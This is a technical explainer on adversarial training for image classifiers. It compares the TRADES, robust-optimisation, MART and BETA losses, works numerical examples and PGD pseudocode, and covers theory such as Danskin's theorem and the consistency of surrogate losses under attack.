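The sum over all classes *j* is the KL divergence from *p* to *q*, which is zero when the two outputs are equal and positive otherwise. The weight β equals 1/λ. Teymourian and colleagues used β = 6, which they cite as the recommended value for CIFAR-10. Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest a value between 1 and 10 in the instructions for the released code.

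The theorem does not justify several of the steps that lead to this formula. Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ to keep the implementation simple and rely on λ to compensate roughly. This is harmless for the hinge loss, where ψ⁻¹ is the identity. But cross-entropy is equivalent to the logistic loss, for which ψ⁻¹ can turn an excess of 0.05 into 0.26. No fixed weight can reproduce this effect, because the ratio changes with the size of the excess.

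They then extend the formula to many classes by replacing φ with a multi-class loss that compares two output vectors. This moves λ from inside the loss, where it rescales the scores, to outside, where it is an ordinary weight. *THAT* (2021) objects that the bound is no longer tight beyond two classes, and that with as many classes as ImageNet has, the many unlikely ones dominate the KL sum. Each unlikely class adds little because its term is weighted by *p*ⱼ, so the second objection matters most when the unlikely classes together hold a considerable share of the probability.

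PGD only approximates the maximum, so the computed TRADES penalty, like the robust-optimisation loss, may understate the worst case. Zhang and colleagues describe both the multi-class extension and the approximate search as heuristics.

There is also some confusion about whether the penalty is cross-entropy or KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues write it as a general loss between the two outputs and report using cross-entropy. The cross-entropy between the clean output *p* and the perturbed output *q* is their KL divergence plus the entropy of *p*, which measures how uncertain the clean output is. This entropy does not depend on the perturbation, so both penalties lead to the same attack. In the weight update, though, cross-entropy would also reward confident clean outputs.

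Sources also differ on which output comes first in the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. If an attack lowers the true-class probability from 0.9 to 0.4 in a two-class problem, the divergence is 0.55 with the clean output first and 0.75 with the attacked output first. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) both put the attacked output first. Zhang and colleagues allow either order.

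Torchattacks, a software library of attacks, implements the TRADES attack with the clean output first, as in the formula above. It passes the attacked output to PyTorch's *KLDivLoss* as the "input" and the clean output as the "target". According to its documentation, *KLDivLoss* multiplies the target by the logarithm of target over input.

### Term by term

The robust-optimisation loss is −ln *q*_y, which splits into two terms that are easy to compare with those of TRADES:

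$$-\ln q_y \;=\; -\ln p_y \;+\; \ln\frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

The first term is the clean cross-entropy, as in TRADES. The second depends only on how far the attack lowers the probability of the true class, while the KL divergence in TRADES depends on the changes in all the class probabilities. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022) makes the same comparison by writing both losses as KL divergences. The robust-optimisation loss is the divergence from the label to the attacked output. TRADES is the sum of the divergence from the label to the clean output and a weighted divergence from the clean output to the attacked one.

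With β = 1 and the same attacked input, the two losses are almost equal when the model is confident and correct. Suppose an attack halves the probability of the true class in a two-class problem. The second term of the robust-optimisation loss is then ln 2 (about 0.69), whatever the initial probability. The KL divergence in TRADES is 0.65 if the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.495, but only 0.14 if it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and 0.02 if it falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

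For two classes, the difference between the second terms has a simple form:

$$\ln\frac{p_y}{q_y}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;=\;(1-p_y)\times(\text{fall in the score})$$

The score is the logit of the true class minus that of the other class. The factor 1 − *p*_y is close to zero when the model is confident in the right answer and close to one when it is confident in a wrong one, so the losses differ on inputs where the model is uncertain or wrong.

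With more than two classes, TRADES also penalises shifts in probability between wrong classes, which the robust-optimisation loss does not. Suppose the true class keeps a probability of 0.6 under attack while two wrong classes swap places, one going from 0.3 to 0.1 and the other from 0.1 to 0.3. The robust-optimisation loss stays at 0.51. The KL divergence is 0.22, so TRADES with β = 6 adds a penalty of 1.32 for a change that doesn't affect the prediction.

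The weight β determines which examples cost most. The table gives both losses for three two-class cases, again assuming the same attacked input.

| True-class probability, clean → attacked | Robust-optimisation loss | TRADES, β = 1 | TRADES, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.6 (stays correct) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| 0.9 → 0.4 (correct, then wrong) | 0.92 | 0.66 | 3.41 |
| 0.2 → 0.15 (wrong throughout) | 1.90 | 1.62 | 1.66 |

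Of the three cases, the stable mistake has the highest robust-optimisation loss. It also has the highest TRADES loss at β = 1, but at β = 6 the correct answer that an attack can overturn has about twice the loss of the stable mistake. The order of these two cases changes at a β of about 2.8. Above about 6.9, which is still inside the suggested range, even the answer that stays correct under attack has a higher TRADES loss than the stable mistake.

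That last result is odd if the aim is robust accuracy, because an answer that stays correct is not a failure. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Robust Alignment*, that robustness requires the predicted label to stay the same, but that a model should be free to change its internal representation and its confidence as the input approaches a decision boundary. The case for the penalty is that the training attack may not have found the worst perturbation. A fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 suggests that a slightly better attack, or the same attack on a similar test image, could succeed, so penalising the fall adds a margin of safety.

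TRADES also lacks the robust-optimisation loss's guarantee that the model answers correctly under the worst attack whenever the loss is below 0.69. Suppose the worst attack lowers the true-class probability from 0.8 to 0.49, so that a two-class model changes its answer. The robust-optimisation loss is then 0.71, but the TRADES loss with β = 1 is only 0.43. A larger β narrows this gap.

### Where the gradients push

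The gradients show what each loss does to the model during a weight update. For the robust-optimisation loss, the gradient with respect to the attacked logit of class *j* is *q*ⱼ − 1 for the true class and *q*ⱼ for any other. The clean logits get no gradient, because the clean input doesn't appear in the loss. For TRADES, the gradients are:

$$\text{attacked logit } j:\quad \beta\,(q_j-p_j)$$

$$\text{clean logit } j:\quad p_j-\mathbf{1}[j=y]\;+\;\beta\,p_j\Big(\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big)$$

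The symbol 𝟏[*j* = *y*] is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. At the attacked input, TRADES uses the clean output as its target, whereas the robust-optimisation loss uses the label. At the clean input, the label and the penalty both contribute to the TRADES gradient. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) derives this gradient in the same way, as a sum of two parts, each computed with one of the outputs held fixed.

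Gradient descent raises a logit when its gradient is negative and lowers it when its gradient is positive. The gradients for the true-class logit in the three cases above are as follows.

| True-class probability | Robust-optimisation, attacked logit | TRADES (β = 6), attacked logit | TRADES (β = 6), clean logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.6 | −0.40 | −1.80 | +0.87 |
| 0.9 → 0.4 | −0.60 | −3.00 | +1.31 |
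| 0.2 → 0.15 | −0.85 | −0.30 | −0.47 |

In the first two cases, TRADES pushes the attacked output up and the clean output down, toward each other. It makes the model less confident on a clean image that it classified correctly, because a less confident clean output is easier for the attacked output to match. On the stable mistake, cross-entropy alone would give the clean logit a gradient of −0.80, but the penalty cancels 0.33 of that. The robust-optimisation loss pushes hardest on this example. The same weights produce both outputs, so the actual change in each output also depends on the network and on the other examples in the minibatch.

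An untrained network gives nearly the same output for every input, so the clean and attacked outputs are almost equal and both parts of the penalty's gradient are close to zero. Consistent with this, *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the clean cross-entropy dominates the TRADES loss in the first epochs. TRADES therefore begins much like ordinary training, and the penalty has more effect as the network learns to tell inputs apart.

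### Two different attackers

The TRADES attacker maximises the KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy, so it looks for the point where the output differs most from the clean output. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that this point need not be the most adversarial one. One training step is as follows, with clipping as in ordinary PGD training.

```
p ← class probabilities at x, held fixed during the attack
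δ ← 0.001 · random normal values
repeat K times:
    q ← class probabilities at x + δ
    g ← gradient of Σ p_j ln(p_j / q_j) with respect to δ
    δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x

# weight update: δ is constant, but p and q both depend on θ
h ← gradient of the mean of −ln p_y + β Σ p_j ln(p_j / q_j)
    with respect to θ
θ ← θ − η · h
```

The random start is necessary because *q* equals *p* at the clean input, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. An attack that began there would never move. A little noise is enough because the sign step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used 10 steps of 0.007 with ε = 0.031, so the attack can reach the edge of the ball in five steps.

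The TRADES attack never uses the label, and the Torchattacks version ignores any labels passed to it. In principle this makes little difference for a correctly classified input, since the largest change in output is usually towards another class, but for a misclassified input it may be towards the correct class.

The two-input linear classifier from the explanation of PGD shows this. At ε = 0.3, the attacker can move its score by up to 0.9 in either direction. The model misclassifies an input with the label +1 and a score of −0.8. The cross-entropy attacker lowers the score to −1.7, which makes the mistake worse. The TRADES attacker maximises the KL divergence, which is 0.076 at a score of −1.7 and 0.094 at +0.1. It therefore raises the score to +0.1, where the model classifies the input correctly.

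The probabilities change fastest near a score of zero, so moving towards the boundary changes the output more. The weight update then brings the two outputs together by raising the score at the clean input, which helps, but the penalty lowers the score at the attacked input, where the model was right. This is the practical effect of dropping the "correctly classified" condition in the proof of Theorem 3.1.

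A real gradient search may not find the best move. In the linear example, the KL divergence rises in both directions from the clean input, so the attack moves in whichever direction the random start favours. The same is true in the mirror-image case, where a correct input has a score of +0.8 and a start on the wrong side leads to a score of 1.7 and a more confident correct answer. Deep networks have many more directions and more complicated slopes, so we can't use the toy model to predict how often this happens in them.

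Gowal and colleagues trained models with each attacker under each loss to separate the effects of the two. Under the TRADES loss, switching to the cross-entropy attacker changed robust accuracy by less than one percentage point, raising it without extra training data and lowering it with extra data. For TRADES, then, the choice of penalty seems to matter more than how the attacker searches.

The penalty ignores the label and compares two outputs of the same model, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding such images to estimate the penalty more accurately.

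### Relatives of TRADES

Penalising a change in output predates TRADES. Stability training, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues published in 2016, penalises the difference between a network's outputs for a clean image and for the same image with Gaussian noise added. When Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, PGD reduced its accuracy from 94.64% to 0.15%, so penalising the effect of random noise evidently gives almost no protection against perturbations chosen to cause errors.

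Takeru Miyato and colleagues' virtual adversarial training already combined a KL penalty with an adversarial perturbation. It is "virtual" because the model's own clean prediction replaces the label, so the method can learn from unlabelled data. To find the perturbation, it takes a short step in a random direction, computes the gradient of the KL divergence there, and scales that gradient to an l-2 length of ε. It usually does this only once, so the search is much weaker than 10-step PGD. During the weight update, the method treats the clean output as a fixed target. In TRADES, the gradient flows through both the clean and adversarial outputs, so the penalty can directly lower the model's confidence on clean images.

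Adversarial logit pairing, from Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow (2018), is closer to the robust-optimisation loss. Its attack uses the label to raise the cross-entropy. The training loss mixes the clean and attacked cross-entropies and adds the Euclidean distance between the clean and attacked logits.

Zhang and colleagues stress that their theory calls for a calibrated loss in the penalty rather than this Euclidean distance. In a two-class problem, moving the score from 0 to 1 changes the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while moving it from 5 to 6 changes it only from 0.993 to 0.998. The distance between logits is the same in both cases, but the KL divergence is 0.12 in the first and 0.0025 in the second, so TRADES penalises a change in score more heavily near the boundary.

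Gowal and colleagues list adversarial logit pairing among the defences that stronger attacks later broke. This does not prove that the Euclidean penalty caused the failure, since the two methods also differ in their attackers and in the rest of the loss.

### MART and the misclassified inputs

An adversarial example is normally an altered version of an input that the model classifies correctly, but during training the attack also runs on inputs that the model already misclassifies. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) asked whether these inputs should be treated differently.

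"Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples" (Wang et al., 2020) reports an experiment with an eight-layer network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD and ε = 8/255. The network reached 87% accuracy on the clean training images. Wang et al. set aside the 13% that it misclassified and an equal number that it classified correctly, then retrained the network several times, changing how they treated one group or the other.

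Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed drastically reduced robust accuracy, while leaving the correctly classified ones unperturbed made little difference. Replacing PGD with the one-step FGSM attack hardly affected robust accuracy when applied to the misclassified images, but lowered it somewhat when applied to the correctly classified ones. Adding a KL penalty to the training loss for either group improved robustness, with a larger gain for the misclassified images. The misclassified images therefore need some perturbation, but the loss applied to them matters more than the strength of the attack.

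Wang and colleagues turned this into a new count of errors. Each input counts once if the attacked answer is wrong. A misclassified input counts once more if the attack changes the answer. For a correctly classified input the second count would add nothing new, because a changed answer is a wrong answer. Replacing these counts with smooth functions gives the loss of their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART):

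$$-\ln q_y-\ln\Big(1-\max_{j\ne y}q_j\Big)+\lambda\,(1-p_y)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term is the robust-optimisation loss. The second grows when the attacked output gives a high probability to any single wrong class, which pushes the model towards a wider margin. The third is the TRADES penalty multiplied by 1 − *p*_y, a smooth substitute for an indicator that the input is misclassified. λ multiplies this penalty, as β does in TRADES. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) sets λ to 6, following the original paper. The attacker is ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy, so it uses the label and never deliberately pushes a misclassified input towards the correct class.

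In the three two-class cases above, with λ = 6, the MART loss is 1.16, 2.16 and 3.84. Like the robust-optimisation loss, it is highest for the stable mistake. The penalty contributes only 0.04 of the 3.84, despite its high weight, because the attack barely changed the output. On a mistake, the penalty can contribute much only when the attack changes the output a lot. *A3T* (2022) describes the weight as a way to reduce the influence of correctly classified inputs and to smooth the model's output around the misclassified ones.

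Smoothing the model's output around a misclassified input may help preserve the wrong answer. *A3T* attributes many misclassifications to very close examples of another class, which prevent the model from fitting the input. It therefore perturbs misclassified inputs in a direction that lowers the loss, so that they distort the decision boundary less. The TRADES attack does not use labels and sometimes perturbs an input in such a direction by chance, but TRADES then penalises the difference between the improved output and the clean one.

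Cui, Tian and colleagues, in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, found another way the model's mistakes distort the penalty. They proved that the KL divergence has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses. One is a cross-entropy with the clean output as its target. The other is a squared error on the differences between pairs of logits, with each pair weighted by the product of its two clean probabilities. When the model misclassifies an image, the pairs with the largest weights include the wrongly predicted class.

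They replaced these weights with ones computed from the average output for the image's true class, so that a single bad prediction no longer determines which logits matter. On CIFAR-100, this raised clean accuracy from 62.69% to 65.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 30.42% to 31.91%. Since both figures improved, at least part of the clean accuracy lost to the original penalty was not needed for robustness.

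## What has been proved about minimax training

TRADES and the robust-optimisation loss both use weight updates computed at the attacked input. They rely on the assumptions that these updates lower the worst-case loss and that a model with a lower worst-case loss makes fewer mistakes under attack. Theorists have proved both assumptions under certain conditions and found counterexamples to each.

### Danskin's theorem

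For a single training example, let *F*(θ) be the highest loss any perturbation in the ball can cause at weights θ. The weight update holds the perturbation δ fixed, although the worst perturbation can change with the weights.

John Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives the rate at which *F* changes when the weights move in a direction *h*:

$$F'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta^*}\; h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

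The maximum is taken over all perturbations δ* that attain the worst-case loss at the current weights. The theorem requires the perturbation ball to be closed and bounded, and *L* to be differentiable in the weights, with a gradient that varies continuously with both the weights and δ. It does not require convexity. If only one perturbation attains the worst-case loss, *F* has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of *L* at that perturbation. A small enough training step then lowers *F*.

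Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in an appendix (Corollary A.2), that the negative gradient at any one worst-case perturbation is a descent direction unless it is zero. Their proof takes the gradient *g* at one worst-case perturbation and moves the weights along +*g*. Because *g*·*g* is one of the candidates in the maximum, *F* rises at a rate of at least ‖*g*‖². They infer from this that *F* falls along −*g*.

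The inference holds for a function with an ordinary gradient, but several worst cases can give *F* a kink, and then it may rise in both directions. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) contains a counterexample to the corollary. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, gives a very short counterexample in his lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (2023). The model has one weight θ, the attacker picks δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a worst case, and δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step in either direction raises |θ|.

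In that example θ = 0 is already the best weight, so no direction could have reduced the worst-case loss. With two weights, the corollary can fail even where some direction would reduce it. Suppose two perturbations, *a* and *b*, tie for the worst case, with gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1). If the attack finds *a*, the update moves the weights along −(1, 0). The loss at *a* falls at rate 1, but the loss at *b* rises at rate (−1, 0)·(−1, 1) = 1, and so does the worst-case loss. A smaller learning rate makes the rise smaller but does not remove it.

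### A direction that lowers every worst case

Latorre and colleagues proposed an alternative update, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes. The defender collects several worst-case perturbations, computes the gradient at each, and looks for the shortest weighted average of these gradients, using nonnegative weights that add up to one. The update then moves in the direction opposite to that average.

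In the two-weight example, the shortest average puts 60% on *a* and 40% on *b*, which gives (0.2, 0.4). A step along −(0.2, 0.4) lowers both losses by 0.2. In Cevher's one-weight example, the gradients at θ = 0 range from −1 to 1, so the shortest average is zero and DDi correctly leaves θ unchanged.

In networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. Batch normalisation rescales intermediate values using their mean and variance over the minibatch. Most image classifiers use it together with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. On those networks ordinary PGD training still did better, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. DDi also needs several attacks per image, while PGD training needs one. Cevher remarks in his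 lecture that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

Part of the reason may be that an update can raise the worst-case loss and still help over several steps. Let the loss at *a* be 1 + θ₁ and the loss at *b* be 1 − θ₁ + θ₂. These losses have the gradients above. The table shows ordinary training with a learning rate of 0.1, where each update uses the gradient at one current worst case.

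| Update | Perturbation used | Weights after | Loss at *a* | Loss at *b* | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | *a* | (−0.1, 0) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | *b* | (0, −0.1) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | *a* | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | *b* | (0, −0.2) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | *a* | (−0.1, −0.2) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first update raises the worst-case loss, but after five updates it has improved. If the loss is convex in the weights, the convex version of Danskin's theorem applies. As stated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), it says that the gradient at any one worst case is a subgradient of *F* (a substitute for the gradient at a kink). Steps along negative subgradients approach the minimum if they shrink at a suitable rate, even though single steps may increase *F*. The loss of a deep network isn't convex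 in its weights, so for such networks this is only a plausible explanation of the improvement.

### How often the conditions hold

*Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) calls the assumption of a unique worst case too strong for most real-life situations. Mądry and colleagues found evidence for this when they restarted PGD from many random points around the same image. The resulting perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the ball and nearly at right angles to one another, but had very similar losses. A plot in Cevher's *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* also shows perturbations from different starts that stay well apart but have similar losses.

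Exact ties are probably rare on a real network, but a near tie causes almost the same trouble. If the loss at *a* were 1.01 and the loss at *b* 1.00, *a* would be the only worst case, and Danskin's theorem would guarantee that small enough steps reduce the worst-case loss. But any step longer than 0.01 along −(1, 0) would increase it, because the loss at *b* would rise above 1.01.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged two other gaps between the theorem and their networks. First, ReLU and max-pooling units make the loss non-differentiable at some weights, which they set aside because training almost never lands exactly on such a point. Second, PGD finds only local maxima. They responded that the theorem still applies if the attacker is restricted to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the global one. This is correct, but it is a weak guarantee for the defender, because the update may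 still raise the loss at perturbations outside that region.

Liang and colleagues discuss a version of the theorem for non-smooth losses, which also requires a truly optimal perturbation. They give an example in which the gradient at a wrongly chosen perturbation is zero, so training stops.

The case for using the method is therefore empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training, though they measured it only with PGD attacks.

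### When the players take turns

Danskin's theorem concerns small weight updates, each with a freshly computed attack. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that training may never converge, even for a linear classifier, if the defender instead trains to the optimum against a fixed set of perturbations before the attacker updates them.

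In this game, the input features are independent of one another once the label is known. Feature *i* has mean μᵢ when the label is +1 and −μᵢ when it is −1. The defender minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights, and the attacker may shift each feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| is at most ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its relation to the label.

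Suppose a feature averages μ = 0.01 on positive examples and the attacker can shift it by up to ε = 0.02. If the model gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers the feature's value by 0.02 on positive examples and raises it by 0.02 on negative ones. The average on positive examples becomes −0.01, so the retrained model gives the feature a zero or negative weight. If that weight is negative, the attacker reverses the shift, the average on positive examples becomes 0.03, and the next model's weight is zero or positive. When there are enough non-robust features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the model keeps relying on these features and the weights never converge.

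The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The attacker shifts the non-robust feature by only 0.01, which makes its average zero for both labels. The feature then carries no information about the label, so the defender gives it zero weight, and the attacker gains nothing by shifting it further. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium has the same classifier, and that it gives zero weight to every non-robust feature.

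They also tested the effect on synthetic data with 2,000 such features and one robust feature that matches the label 70% of the time. Alternating training produced a model with perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Minimising the exact worst-case loss, which has a formula for linear models, gave 70% clean and robust accuracy.

Balcan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate handwritten 0s from 1s at ε = 64/255, making five weight updates between attacks. After ten rounds, its robust accuracy was about 20%, compared with about 80% for the exact method. With one update per attack, the two methods produced about equally robust classifiers. This follows from the formula for the linear case, although Balcan and colleagues call it surprising. When a margin is small enough for the hinge loss to be positive, the worst-case loss is 1 − *y*(*w*·*x*) + ε‖*w*‖₁. Its gradient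 is −*yx* + ε sign(*w*), which is also the gradient of the ordinary hinge loss at the attacked input. The first update after each attack is therefore a step of gradient descent on the exact worst-case loss, but any further updates use perturbations computed for earlier weights.

The cycling theorem doesn't directly describe PGD adversarial training, because PGD training updates the model once per attack. The theorem is more relevant to shortcuts that reuse old perturbations, and to training for a long time on a fixed set of adversarial examples.

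General theory gives few guarantees for deep networks. Cevher quotes results on minimax problems whose objectives are smooth but neither convex for the minimiser nor concave for the maximiser. For these problems, deciding whether even an approximate solution exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. But these results cover the worst case, and training problems may be easier. In one simplified setting, *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) proves that, after an initial phase, the adversarial training loss falls towards zero at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of updates. The proof covers only the loss on training examples, so it doesn't imply robustness on new ones.

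### An attacker with the wrong target

Even an attack that finds the exact maximum of the cross-entropy can miss a perturbation that causes a misclassification. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example, shown here with ten classes. One perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09, and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The model still classifies the input correctly, but the loss is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, so the model is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first perturbation, and the model appears to have withstood it.

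The same can happen in a three-class linear model. The scores are (−*x*₂, −*x*₁, *x*₁), and the input (0, −1) belongs to the first class, which has a score of 1 while the others have 0. With an l-2 limit of 0.8, cross-entropy is highest for the perturbation (0, 0.8). This lowers the first score to 0.2, which is still the highest, and gives a loss of 0.97. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) gives scores of about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the model predicts the third class, but the loss is only 0.92. Cross-entropy depends on how the true class's score compares with all the other scores together, whereas a mistake requires only one of them to exceed it.

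This problem does not arise with two classes, because the loss then depends only on the difference between the two scores. The perturbation with the highest loss therefore also has the lowest margin, so it causes an error if any perturbation does.

A worst-case cross-entropy below 0.69 rules out every mistake, because any perturbation that causes a mistake has a loss of at least 0.69. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that using a surrogate loss for the attacker "voids all guarantees" on robustness. However, a high worst-case loss doesn't mean that an attack can succeed, so the defender may spend effort on images that no perturbation can break. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can also pass over a perturbation that causes a mistake for a harmless one with a higher loss, so a tester who runs only this attack will overestimate robustness.

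Their remedy is to give the players different objectives:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*\text{ maximises }\;\max_{j\ne y}\big(f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here *f*ⱼ is the logit of class *j*. The attacker looks for the perturbation that puts the logit of some wrong class furthest above that of the true class. If this lead is positive, the model makes a mistake; if the largest possible lead is negative, no perturbation in the ball can cause one. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on the error. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker and defender optimise different objectives.

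In practice, the attack runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the best result. Robey and colleagues call it BETA, for "best targeted attack". The guarantee again assumes exact maximisation, but each search can still stop at a local maximum. With this change, Danskin's theorem also no longer justifies holding δ fixed when computing the gradient, because the attacked input no longer maximises the loss that the defender differentiates. The gradient can therefore be wrong even when there is only one best attack.

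They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested each model with five attacks. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy under any of these attacks, both at the checkpoint that did best on validation data and at the end of training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest robust accuracy, end of training |
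|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

The robust accuracy of 10-step BETA is less than one percentage point higher than that of 10-step PGD at the best checkpoint, but almost five points higher at the end of training, because BETA's barely falls. Robey and colleagues attribute this to the corrected objective and say that BETA eliminates robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test data while still rising on training data. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, since BETA also runs a separate search for each wrong class and takes much longer to train.

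When used to evaluate trained models, BETA gave robust accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's on nine leading CIFAR-10 defences and ran about five times faster. An existing targeted attack with the same number of steps did as well or slightly better.

### When a lower loss means fewer errors

BETA corrects the attacker's objective, but the defender still minimises a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if the error rate approaches its lowest possible value whenever the surrogate loss does. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe showed in 2006 that, without an attacker, consistency is equivalent to calibration, a condition on each input separately.

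This equivalence fails when an attacker can perturb the inputs. The score at one point affects the worst case for every input within ε of it, so the defender can't choose the best score for each input separately. Han Bao, Clayton Scott and Masashi Sugiyama showed in 2020 that no convex surrogate is calibrated for robust classification with linear models. Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues corrected and extended their results in 2021, and proved that calibration does not guarantee consistency in this setting. In 2022 Laurent Meunier and colleagues showed that no convex surrogate is consistent in the adversarial setting.

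A classifier can have a worst-case logistic loss close to the minimum and still have a robust error far above the minimum. Suppose every example has the same input *x*, with the label +1 half the time and −1 the other half. A classifier that always answers +1 has a robust error of 1/2, and none can do better. Now consider a classifier with a score of 0.01 at *x* and −0.01 at a neighbouring point inside the ball. The attacker moves the input to the neighbouring point when the label is +1 and leaves it at *x* when the label is −1. The classifier is then always wrong, so its robust error is 1. Yet its worst-case logistic loss is 0.698, and the minimum for any classifier is ln 2, or 0.693. As the two scores shrink towards zero, the loss approaches this minimum but the robust error stays at 1.

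A score near zero on such an input does no harm without an attacker, because both answers are equally good, but it lets an attacker choose the answer after seeing the label. The same ambiguity can arise when labels aren't random. If a positive and a negative example are less than 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them.

The ramp loss avoids the problem. It is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. With ρ = 1, the always-wrong classifier has a worst-case ramp loss of 1, while one that always outputs a score of 1 has a loss of 1/2.

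If the defender may use any classifier, minimising the worst-case ramp loss also minimises the robust error for any distribution. The ramp loss is never lower than the error count, so the worst-case ramp loss is at least the robust error. The defender can make the two equal by replacing every score with ρ or −ρ, which doesn't change any answers. Their lowest possible values are therefore the same, and a classifier's excess robust error is never greater than its excess ramp loss. Natalie Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed characterised all the consistent losses in 2023. On an ambiguous input like the one above, a consistent loss must have a lower average at some nonzero score than at zero, which no convex loss does.

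Real models can't represent every classifier. Awasthi and colleagues found restricted families of models for which no continuous surrogate is consistent on every distribution. The argument for the ramp loss can fail if the family limits the size of the scores, because the models may not be able to output the scores ρ and −ρ that the argument relies on.

H-consistency bounds, where H is the family of models, take this restriction into account. They limit how far a model's error exceeds the lowest error in H, given how far its surrogate loss exceeds the lowest surrogate loss in H. They also include a correction for the gap between the best single model in H and the best choice made separately at each input. Awasthi, Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong introduced these bounds in 2022, and Zhong collected them in a doctoral thesis in 2025. The bounds give useful guarantees under attack for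 ramp-type losses but cannot do so for worst-case convex losses, because the example above has an excess loss close to zero and an excess error of 1/2.

The ramp loss is hard to train with because it is flat for negative margins, so an input that is easily misclassified under attack produces no gradient. Mao, Mohri and Zhong therefore derived smoother losses in 2023. Much like TRADES, these add a loss on the clean input to a penalty on how much an attack changes the differences between class scores.

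### Consequences for the two losses

Danskin's theorem applies to both the robust-optimisation loss and TRADES. In TRADES, the attacker maximises the KL divergence. The clean cross-entropy doesn't depend on δ, so the same perturbation also maximises the defender's whole loss. If the maximiser is unique, the TRADES update uses the true gradient of the worst-case loss, provided that gradients flow through both the clean and perturbed outputs. This argument doesn't apply to MART, because its attacker maximises cross-entropy while its defender minimises a different loss.

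Exact ties between worst-case perturbations are easier to find in TRADES than in the robust-optimisation loss. In a two-class linear model with nonzero weights, only one perturbation maximises the cross-entropy. But for an input exactly on the decision boundary, where the model is least certain, raising or lowering the score by the full amount gives the same KL divergence, so two perturbations maximise it.

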